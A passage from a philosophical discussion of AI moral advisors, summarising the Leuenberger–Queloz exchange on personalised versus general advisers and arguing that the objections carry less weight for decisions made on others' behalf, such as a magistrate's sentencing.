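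Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a published commentary on Queloz's article, argued that this favours general AI advisers over ones fitted to each user's own values. Personalisation could do harm. If an adviser had learned from the man's past choices that he likes security, it might keep steering him towards consulting just when he was beginning to care about something else. In reply, Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, took up the argument against personalisation and added that the lack of system among truths about value also limits general advisers. A general adviser could explain both careers without pressing the man's old preferences on him, but it couldn't tell him which considerations matter most to him.

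These arguments apply less well to decisions people make for others. A magistrate who sentences an old friend has to take responsibility for the sentence, but it should not depend on what she discovers about herself. The defendant and the public want her to give justice, mercy and loyalty their proper importance in the case. If an AI system could do that better than she can, the fact that decisions about one's own life are personal would not be a good reason for her to ignore its advice.
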